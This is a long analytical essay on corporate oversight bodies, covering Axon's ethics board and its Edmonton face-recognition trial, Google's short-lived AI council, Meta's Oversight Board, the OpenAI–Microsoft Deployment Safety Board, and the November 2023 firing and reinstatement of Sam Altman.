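Axon paused the drone project at almost the same time, and accounts disagree about which came first. In Futurism, Noor Al-Sibai reported that the company was already withdrawing the plan but that this was not enough to keep the members. The Record puts the pause after the resignations. The digital rights group EFF (2022), whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine, says they formally announced their resignations on 6 June, so Smith may have known beforehand that they were leaving. EFF also thanked the people who had objected on social media. The public reaction and the threat of resignations probably reinforced each other, and these accounts aren't enough to separate their effects.

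The pause was short, and it did Axon little harm because the drone was years from sale. Seven months later, in January 2023, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies at an Axon conference. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. That September the company told The Markup that it was still exploring Taser drones but had none to sell. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, put forward a shareholder proposal to end the project. Axon replied that, according to its own analysis, a drone could probably have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. It did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

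Smith had wanted a Taser drone for a long time. In a 2019 book he imagined one stopping a shooting at a daycare centre, and Friedman called the drone "one of his dreams". By contrast, nobody at Axon was building a face matching product when the company accepted the board's advice that same year. The board had the same formal powers in both cases, so how strongly the chief executive wanted the product probably explains much of the difference.

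Resigning also used up most of the members' leverage. They could threaten to resign over several decisions, but once they left, they no longer saw Axon's plans or had any claim to be consulted. They could still publicize their objections, because their non-disclosure agreements no longer stopped them from discussing what Smith had revealed when he announced the drone. In January 2023, the month of Axon's conference, they published their reasons for the vote. This gave legislators and police forces a detailed list of safeguards to demand, but it didn't persuade Axon to drop the project.

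In September 2022, Axon introduced a replacement of its own design, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, a panel of academics and community leaders. According to The Markup, an Axon executive vice president led the council, which advised on "a limited number of products per year." A year after the council's launch, Axon's website had no reports from it and no copy of its operating principles, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Because a company executive led it, the council was closer to an internal committee than the old board was, though Axon still described it as independent in October 2026.

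### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a live trial of face recognition on body cameras. Up to 50 officers would wear the cameras until the end of the month, in daylight only. The software looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and another 724 with warrants for serious crimes. It was supposed to run only when officers were responding to a call or investigating something. The officers received no alerts during the trial, and trained staff checked the possible matches later.

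Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch. On that description, Axon had not broken its 2019 promise, which covered only commercial products. He said that Axon had kept researching the technology in the laboratory and that it had become much more accurate. Axon's assurance in 2019 that no staff were working on a face matching product was a weak guarantee, because the company could run the trial without its own developers. It used software from a supplier it declined to name, which CBC News later identified as the Israeli firm Corsight AI.

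Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations, and that he wanted more evidence that the technology had improved since the board rejected it. He did not object to pilots in principle, but thought this one lacked transparency and accountability. "They found an agency willing to go ahead," he said. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. So it was unclear whether the technology met the board's condition of equal accuracy, and the board that was supposed to judge this no longer existed.

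Alberta's privacy law required police to submit a privacy assessment to the province's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, and they did so on the day they announced the trial. Her office warned that she had not approved it. According to Biometric Update, the police replied that the regulations required "submission" and did not oblige them to wait for an answer. If they were right, the commissioner could review the trial but not delay it. Edmonton's police commission, which oversees the force, had looked at the plan in September and raised no objection.

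In April 2026 the commissioner was still reviewing the project, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). The police had not yet published their own report on the trial, and the commission's chair expected to see it before they took any further steps. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* adds that a fault had stopped the matching for a week and that police had asked to extend the trial into January. Kate Robertson of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which studies surveillance technology, told CBC that the trial was probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada. She also disputed that it had any legal basis, but the commission's chair maintained that it did.

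The trial did not immediately make face recognition a normal feature of police cameras. In July 2026, Ottawa's police board approved a purchase of Axon cameras without built-in face recognition, Biometric Update reported. When Axon (2026) announced its Body 5 camera in October, it promised 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models but did not list face recognition among the features. One version has an extra lens that lets officers scan a driver's licence and check for warrants.

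Axon's restraint lasted about six and a half years, from June 2019 to the first live trial, long enough to matter to people whom police would otherwise have scanned. But the promise had no end date and no test for when Axon could withdraw it, and nobody outside the company had the right to decide when that would be justified. Axon kept the promise while the technology was poor and face recognition was politically toxic, then loosened it after judging the technology good enough and finding a willing police force. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board in 2022, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a "backstop" because commercial interests can easily override ethics. Axon's record supports him, though in Edmonton the law would also have needed to require approval before the trial began.

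### Google's external council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, three months before Axon's board published its report. The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. They were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as face recognition, but Google could disregard anything they recommended.

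More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council over her statements on transgender rights and the foundation's position on immigration. The choice of a drone company's chief executive also revived an argument inside Google about military work. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, said he would not serve. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google dissolved it and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

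The council ended before it had advised on anything, so its end is evidence of how much power Google's employees had, but not of whether executives would have listened to the council. Employees can put pressure on an oversight body, as well as on executives, by threatening to leave or start a public row, as OpenAI's staff did on a larger scale in November 2023.

Axon's board had faced a similar dispute over its membership. The 42 groups that wrote to it in 2018 warned that it would have no legitimacy unless it gave a central place to people from heavily policed communities. The board survived, probably in part because these critics were outside the company and Axon didn't depend on them to build its products. The board also responded by adding members, at least one of them from an affected community. EFF had signed the letter, and its litigation director later joined the board in a personal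 capacity. Google had announced its council's full membership before the council had done any work that might have earned it support. Removing James would probably have angered conservatives, and keeping her would have prolonged the conflict with staff, so closing the council was the easiest option.

Google's employees had already won a larger dispute over military AI in 2018, when thousands protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. That June the company published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google dropped those commitments in February 2025, after six years and eight months, slightly longer than Axon waited before testing face recognition on the street.

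## 2020 to 2026: Meta's Oversight Board, binding on posts and advisory on policy

Axon and Google could reject anything their advisers recommended. Meta gave up part of that freedom when its Oversight Board began work in 2020. The board's rulings on individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads bind the company, but its advice on policy does not. The board had 20 members in July 2026, from a variety of countries and political backgrounds (Oversight Board, 2026). The same people issue the rulings and the advice, so it's possible to compare how Meta treats each.

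### The trust, the company and the members

In October 2019 Meta created a trust under Delaware law and cannot take back the money it pays in. The June 2025 bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) let Meta select the trustees, who include three to six individuals and a corporate trustee. The trust works through a limited liability company that employs the board's staff and contracts with each board member. The individual trustees manage this company with the board's co-chairs, who joined them in a reorganisation described in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. The managers approve the budget but must stay out of content decisions, except that the co-chairs hear cases as ordinary members.

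Meta chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other original members jointly with them. Now a committee of the board finds candidates, the members vote on them, and the individual managers appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total. The managers can remove a member early for breaking the code of conduct, but not because of a ruling.

Meta cannot easily rewrite these terms, whereas Axon's board had no comparable protection. The charter can change only if Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the board all agree (Oversight Board, 2023). Meta can amend the bylaws on its own duties more freely, but it needs the individual managers' consent, and it cannot remove one of the board's powers unless two-thirds of the board agree.

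### What Meta must carry out

A user who has lost an appeal inside Meta has 15 days to take the case to the board. Meta can also refer cases. A committee of members selects the ones to hear, preferring those most likely to guide later decisions. A panel of five members, including at least one from the region most affected, then drafts a ruling. The full board sees the draft and can, by majority vote, send the case to a new panel. The board aims to finish within 90 days of announcing the case. It can expedite a case, which then takes at most 30 days, but only if Meta asks for this or consents.

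Meta then has seven days to restore or remove the post, or change its warning screen, unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it decides this is feasible. When the board recommends a policy change, Meta must consider it and reply publicly within 60 days, but it can say no.

The board has only the powers its charter lists. It cannot review private messages, Marketplace listings or anything on WhatsApp. Meta must supply the basic history of a case and its reasons for the original decision, but it can refuse requests for more information if it thinks the board does not reasonably need it.

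It is unclear who could take Meta to court for ignoring a ruling. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) argues that the rulings "technically bind no one" and have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. That may go too far, because Meta has a contract with the company that runs the board. But the charter describes this contract only as an agreement to provide services to Meta, and it doesn't give users a right to sue. The main pressure on Meta to comply is probably publicity. Anyone who reads a ruling can check whether the post is still up, so Meta could hardly defy the board unnoticed.

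### The record on rulings and recommendations

There is no known case of Meta openly refusing a board order to restore or remove a post. The bylaws require Meta to report what it did after each ruling, and the board's annual report covers how quickly Meta acted.

The record on policy advice is harder to interpret because Meta and the board each do their own counting. The board's 2024 report counted 317 recommendations since 2021 and classed 74% of them as implemented, in progress, or described by Meta as work it already did. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That leaves about 65 outside even this broad category. Neither percentage separates full adoption from partial adoption, and exploring feasibility may not lead to implementation.

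Meta also published a status list for the second half of 2025, which covers 89 recommendations:

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

By Meta's own account, it had completed 21 of the 89 recommendations, or just under a quarter. It had finished half of those on transparency but only 14% of those on policy. The list covers only part of the total at one point in time, so these shares don't describe the whole period since 2021. Douek's more basic objection is that all such counts track whether Meta made a change, not whether the change improved anything for users.

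### Hun Sen's video and his accounts

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence in a speech streamed on his Facebook page. Meta judged the video newsworthy, left it up, and referred the case to the board. In June, a few weeks before a national election, the board ordered Meta to remove the video. It also recommended suspending Hun Sen's Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months.

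Meta removed the video. In August it declined to suspend the accounts, saying this would be inconsistent with its policies. Douek cites the Washington Post's headline on the ruling as a sign of how seriously the press took the board, but that headline was about the suspension Meta declined to make.

The split follows from the board's charter, which lets it instruct Meta to allow or remove content but not to suspend the person who posted it. The binding part of the decision took down one speech that had already been online for more than five months, while the advisory part would have kept a head of government off Facebook during an election campaign. The ruling still changed the outcome for the video, which Meta had considered and decided to keep.

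Meta can also accept advice in some form without doing what the board wanted. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to evaluate its election work in a measurable way and share the metrics. Meta now refers to an "elections integrity framework" in its updates on that case. But in October 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published only measures of activity, such as how many accounts it had removed, and none of how well its enforcement worked. They were responding to new mistakes, including Meta's removal of the "No Kings" protest movement's Instagram account before the American midterms and its restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

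### The January 2025 changes

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes. Users write notes on misleading posts, and Meta displays a note when contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta also removed rules against calling gay people mentally ill or women "household objects or property", and it stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to too much censorship, but Meta published no error rates to support this.

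Meta did not consult the board first, as Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'* notes. It had no duty to, since the charter lets Meta decide when to ask for policy advice. Fortune (2025) reported that Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the board, said the decision looked like "buckling to political pressure", though he was speaking only for himself.

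The board could not suspend the changes, but it had pending cases that raised the same issues. Board member Paolo Carozza said in Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies* that the board was already working to address the rewritten rules. In April 2025 it ruled on a group of cases and made 17 recommendations on the overhaul. The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* quotes the board's criticism that Meta announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The board also said Meta had shared no information about any prior assessment of their effects on human rights.

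Meta did consult the board on the next step, expanding Community Notes abroad, but asked only which factors should lead it to leave a country out. In its answer, published in March 2026, the board said the notes could improve debate but could also cause harm in repressive states, in conflicts and around some elections. It made no recommendation on whether Meta should expand them at all, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

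The board asked to see Meta's criteria every six months during the initial expansion, with evidence of how Meta had applied them to each country. Meta classed this request as "implementing in part" in its *Community Notes PAO* and promised updates, saying it would discuss their format and content with the board. In September 2026, Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The board's co-chairs said they had not yet received the first report (Oversight Board, 2026).

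The board's co-chairs did credit Meta with following their advice to test carefully before a wider launch, so the consultation may have slowed the expansion. It had less effect on Meta's plans for fact-checking. Meta had told the board that Community Notes and fact-checking served distinct purposes, but its September announcement raised the possibility of phasing fact-checking out. The company now wanted notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The co-chairs urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, and pointed out that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

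### Whether the veto covers only what is cheap

Sceptics can argue that Meta complies because each ruling affects so little. Meta's systems make millions of decisions about speech every day, while a panel may spend three months on one post. Executives usually gain almost nothing by defying a ruling (G in the earlier rule is close to zero), so a small risk of embarrassment is enough to make them comply. On this view, Meta's compliance is almost no evidence of how it would treat a binding order to bring back fact-checking.

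Douek adds that the board has often avoided definitive answers in its hardest cases. The suspension of Donald Trump fits her description. In May 2021 the board agreed that he had broken Facebook's rules by praising the Capitol rioters, but found that Meta's "indefinite" suspension broke them too. Instead of setting a new penalty itself, the board left the choice to Meta, which chose a two-year suspension.

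Each ruling can reach beyond one post, but this is a fairly weak defense of the board. The charter treats earlier rulings as "highly persuasive" in similar cases, though these precedents guide later panels more than they guide Meta's moderators. Meta also has to consider applying rulings to identical posts, but Meta decides whether that is feasible.

There is better evidence for the value of published advice. The board credits its recommendations with getting Meta to label content made or altered with AI, a change that must affect far more posts than all the board's rulings combined. Meta may have had other reasons, but it also credits the board with smaller improvements. Writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) says the company now gives users more specific notices when it removes posts after a government reports them as illegal. The share of users it notifies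 when it restricts their posts under local law is approaching 100%. Despite her criticism, Douek agrees that the board has won meaningful reforms, including some that activists had sought for years without success.

Meta thus often follows advice when it has little to lose, and it has resisted advice that would change its strategy or restrict a powerful politician. This suggests that Meta's potential losses from complying matter at least as much as whether a decision is binding. The comparison can't settle the question, because Meta also has little to lose from nearly everything the board can order. One of the few exceptions was the order to remove Hun Sen's video, which Meta followed even though removing a prime minister's speech just before an election risked angering his government.

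### AI-generated posts and a smaller budget

The board now regularly rules on AI-generated content. In the second half of 2025 it decided its first case on a celebrity endorsement manipulated with AI. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician that contained hate speech against refugees. It also overruled Meta in 2026 over an AI-generated sexualised video. All of these rulings concern what people post, and the board has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model.

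The board's remit has also grown a little. Meta agreed to let it review, for the first time, how the company disables whole accounts, a kind of decision on which the board could only advise in Hun Sen's case. The board found that the ban it examined raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

Meanwhile, the board's funding is shrinking. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and later added $150 million. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut funding significantly in 2026, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. It also reported that staff expected another round of layoffs and that Meta was referring fewer cases. In May 2026 the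 board announced a further $13 million to fund it through 2028, according to Reuters, which is less than half of what Meta had earlier promised for a single year.

The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't punish an unwelcome ruling by taking back money already in it. But Meta can decline to add more, and under the bylaws it will decide future funding after reviewing the board's effectiveness. Members who want the board to survive past 2028 therefore have a reason to avoid antagonising Meta, even though nobody can remove them for a ruling.

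Other customers would make the board less dependent on Meta. Carozza, now a co-chair, wants to share the board's experience with AI developers, and one option discussed in 2026 was for the trust to create a new body to serve other platforms. According to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, the board had taken steps towards working with other companies, but Meta had so far declined to go along. Any company that signed up would also have to decide which of its decisions the board could overrule.

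## 2022 to 2023: the release board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

OpenAI's founders were discussing a veto over releases before the organisation existed. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Sam Altman sent Elon Musk a plan for its bylaws. The board of directors would have to consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The contracts could have given the rule some force, because a researcher who ignored it might have lost their job.

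By the time OpenAI had a model that worried people, it also relied on the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft, its main investor. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of the language model GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, before OpenAI launched the model publicly in March 2023. Altman also allegedly made two false statements about the safety board's reviews, one to OpenAI's directors and one to his chief technology officer, Mira Murati.

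### What the safety board could decide

Microsoft (2023) described the arrangement in a statement to the British government that October. The companies had set up the safety board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold went to the board before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a product such as a search engine. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then carried out its own review of the finished product. By the time of the statement, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

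Microsoft pointed out that the companies had done this well before any law required it. Without such a law, no regulator could punish them for skipping a review. In its statement, Microsoft didn't name the safety board's members, explain how they reached decisions, or mention any penalty for releasing a model without approval. It described a duty to review models more clearly than a right to block their release.

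If that duty was part of a contract between the two companies, each could have enforced it against the other. But OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, according to Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI would have risked a great deal by suing Microsoft over a small product test. OpenAI's directors could punish their own executives for bypassing the safety board, but only if they found out about it.

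### The test in India

Microsoft ran the test on Bing, its search engine, with users in India. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, gave the sworn evidence in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. She said Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Because Campbell worked at OpenAI and not on Bing, she may have been repeating what colleagues had told her.

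Madhyamam, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. According to press accounts, Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

It is unclear whether Altman knew about the test at the time of that meeting. According to the same account, OpenAI's leadership was not told when the test began. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from more junior staff. If Altman didn't know, Microsoft was at fault, as was whoever at OpenAI knew and didn't tell him. If he did know, he kept his directors from learning that their main partner had ignored the safety process.

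Microsoft's explanations changed. In February 2023, after Bing's chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That could be true of the first tests, but it leaves out the later one. Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had, Madhyamam reported.

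A public hint had appeared on 23 November 2022, when a user complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum (Fortune, 2023). The complaint doesn't establish which model wrote the offending replies. Outsiders also couldn't have checked whether the safety board had approved the test, because the companies didn't publish the board's decisions.

### Three features, one approval

That same winter, OpenAI's directors were considering how to release three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman told them the safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, a director and AI policy researcher, asked for proof and found that the board had approved only one.

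This account is a journalist's reconstruction and favours the directors who later dismissed Altman, so it deserves some caution. Sworn testimony supports the background, but not the count of approvals. Toner testified that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to the board not being informed, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley testified that the nonprofit's structure depended on executives keeping directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, as Piedmont Exedra reported.

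In this case Toner could correct the claim before it did any damage, because the directors were still deciding about the release and the documents existed, but she first had to suspect that something was wrong. A director who took the chief executive's word would have approved the other two features believing that experts had already examined them.

### Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo

In a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI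 CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman*, 2026).

The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. That year, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, included the episode in a memo to the independent directors, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. Sutskever said in his October 2025 deposition that he had got this information from Murati and had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. His testimony therefore confirms that Murati was making the accusation in 2023, well before the lawsuit, but it isn't independent evidence that the accusation was true.

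Accounts conflict on whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the safety review. Murati said she made sure the model went to the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory. But Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review, and asked an expert witness to assume this was true. Murati's version is more credible, even though it comes from a minor website, because she was the executive involved and was under oath. If she is right, Altman's statement could have led the model to skip the review, but she prevented that.

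The expert, former Columbia law dean David Schizer, said a nonprofit's directors could not accept what Molo described even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but the reasoning is sound. Executives who skip a review do so without knowing what it would find, so a good outcome doesn't show that skipping it was reasonable.

Altman's reported answers in court were general. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Molo asked if he knew that McCauley had accused him of creating a culture of lying, he replied that he had not heard her testimony, Futurism reported. Neither answer addresses what he told Murati. OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft denied the lawsuit's allegations as a whole, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk,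 Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, and OpenAI called the case an attempt to undermine a competitor. The jury rejected Musk's suit that month, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but its task was not to decide who was right about the safety review.

Altman may have honestly mistaken an ambiguous remark by Kwon for permission to release a variant of an approved model without a new review. Murati, who spoke to both men, didn't believe that. She also testified to a wider pattern of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among*). Musk's lawyers were using testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*,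 2026), so they had a strong incentive to choose the most damaging passages.

### How a release gets past a veto

A veto over releases works only if someone submits the release, directors can check a record of the decision, and skipping the review has consequences. The safety board lacked at least one of these conditions in each episode.

| Episode | Submission | Record for directors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
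| Test in India | Missing: Microsoft started without approval | Missing: McCauley heard informally | None reported |
| Three GPT-4 features | Unclear for two of them, but the directors had not yet agreed to release them | Available, but only because Toner asked | None reported at the time |
| GPT-4 Turbo | In doubt until Murati stepped in, by her account | Inadequate: Sutskever did not know whether a review took place | None from the safety board |

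The first arrangement is the easiest to overlook, because a charter can describe a strong veto without saying who decides whether a release needs review. With GPT-4 Turbo, that decision apparently rested on what the lawyers had said, or on Altman's account of it. Review thresholds can be disputed, since a faster version of an approved model may or may not count as a new one. The reviewers should settle such disputes themselves, because executives could otherwise avoid a refusal by deciding that no review is needed.

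Even occasional bypasses can seriously weaken a review. Suppose a company plans ten releases, two of them dangerous, and three skip the review. If the three are chosen at random, the reviewers will see an average of 1.4 of the dangerous releases. If executives choose the three they think the reviewers are most likely to refuse, the reviewers may see neither. Their record would then consist of seven sensible approvals and no refusals, and to outsiders the company would seem to have proposed only safe models.

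Engineers could make submission harder to avoid by setting up the servers so that a model cannot go live without the reviewers' electronic approval. For the test in India, Microsoft's servers would have needed this control as well as OpenAI's, because Microsoft had both the model and the users and could run the test without OpenAI's help. A partner that receives a copy of a model before the review ends can bypass a veto more easily than the developer's own staff.

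Keeping a reliable record would take less work. The safety board's secretary could send directors a list of approvals, refusals and pending reviews, without going through the chief executive. Directors could compare it with a list of every model that had reached users, including in small tests. This would have exposed the claim about the three features immediately, and Sutskever could have checked whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through a review. It would have exposed the Indian test only if Microsoft had to report its tests too. In May 2024, OpenAI's directors formed a Safety and Security Committee that included directors, which gave some of them a more direct view of safety decisions.

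The penalty is the hardest of the three to arrange. By the earlier rule of thumb for defiance, Microsoft had little reason to wait. It gained early feedback from real users, few people were likely to notice, and OpenAI probably had little means of punishing its main investor if someone did. Medical researchers who bypass a review board put their whole institution's federal funding at risk, as happened at Johns Hopkins. A comparable term in a contract between two AI companies might suspend the partner's access to new models for some months after an unapproved test. OpenAI would have needed a strong bargaining position to get Microsoft to agree to that term, and enforcing it would have required even more leverage.

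Publicity could not easily replace a formal penalty either. When Axon's chief executive announced Taser drones without consulting his ethics board, nine members resigned and publicly explained why. The Deployment Safety Board reviewed unreleased models in private, and Microsoft didn't name the board's members even when describing the board to a government. If a member had resigned over the test in India, few people outside the two companies would have known to ask why.

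The safety board still had some influence. Microsoft says the safety board reviewed GPT-4, and Murati apparently insisted on a review of GPT-4 Turbo. The disputed statements also suggest that approval mattered inside OpenAI. If Altman made them as described, he told the directors that the safety board had agreed, and told Murati that lawyers had made its agreement unnecessary. Neither claim would have helped him much if people at OpenAI had regarded the review as a formality.

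The strongest penalty available inside OpenAI was for the directors to dismiss Altman. That was far too drastic a response to one inaccurate statement about a review, and it could not penalize Microsoft. The directors dismissed him in November 2023, after these episodes had helped convince them that they could not trust what he told them.

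## November 2023: OpenAI's board fires its chief executive and takes him back

Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of those four had agreed to leave the board. OpenAI's staff, executives and largest investor had wanted Altman back, and the directors had publicly given little more than one sentence to explain why they dismissed him. Nobody took the directors to court or showed that they had exceeded their powers.

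### A board with nobody above it

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both. Its members were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora. The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, and the board's basic duty was to advance the mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, as OpenAI (2023) stressed when it announced the dismissal.

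A nonprofit has no shareholders who could replace its directors, so OpenAI's directors chose their own successors and could remove one another. Investors in the for-profit company, including Microsoft, whose investments totaled $13 billion, had a claim on its profits but no right to remove a director. State attorneys general supervise charities and could have investigated the board, but probably not within a week.

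David Schizer, Elon Musk's expert on nonprofits, testified that a board can properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reported McCauley's testimony that, when she joined the board in 2018, she believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". She was right on paper, because OpenAI's directors, unlike the overseers at Axon and Meta, could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and nobody could overrule them.

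### From the vote to the return

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The document they signed also made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

The board announced the decision on Friday. It said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in doing its job. It gave no examples. It also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as president and report to Murati. He quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. Three more people then left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

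Over the weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of the combined company. Sutskever described this in sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He thought the call with Anthropic was on Saturday, or possibly Sunday. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

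By Sunday the directors were also negotiating over Altman's return. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, the interim chief they had just appointed, had moved to rehire him. D'Angelo looked for an arrangement his colleagues could accept, but Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected it. The board then announced that it "firmly stands by its decision" and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch. At about half past two on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied that they were "directionally very bad."

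Nadella announced within hours that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI group, and that OpenAI's staff could follow them. On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. About 95% of some 770 employees eventually signed (Field's count, more than 750, is slightly higher). Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after he and the other directors announced the dismissal.

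On Tuesday Altman exchanged texts with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives about who should sit on a new board. That evening he proposed Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers too "mercurial". Altman also disliked the arrangement but would accept it to save the company, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. The old board agreed that night, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again.

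A week later, OpenAI published the terms. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their seats on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened.

### The employees and the share sale

Many of the people who signed the letter had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its valuation earlier that year. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so employees could rarely sell their shares. A hypothetical employee who owned 0.01% of the company would have held shares worth $8.6 million at that price. The buyers had not yet paid and had good reason to back out if OpenAI was losing its leaders and researchers.

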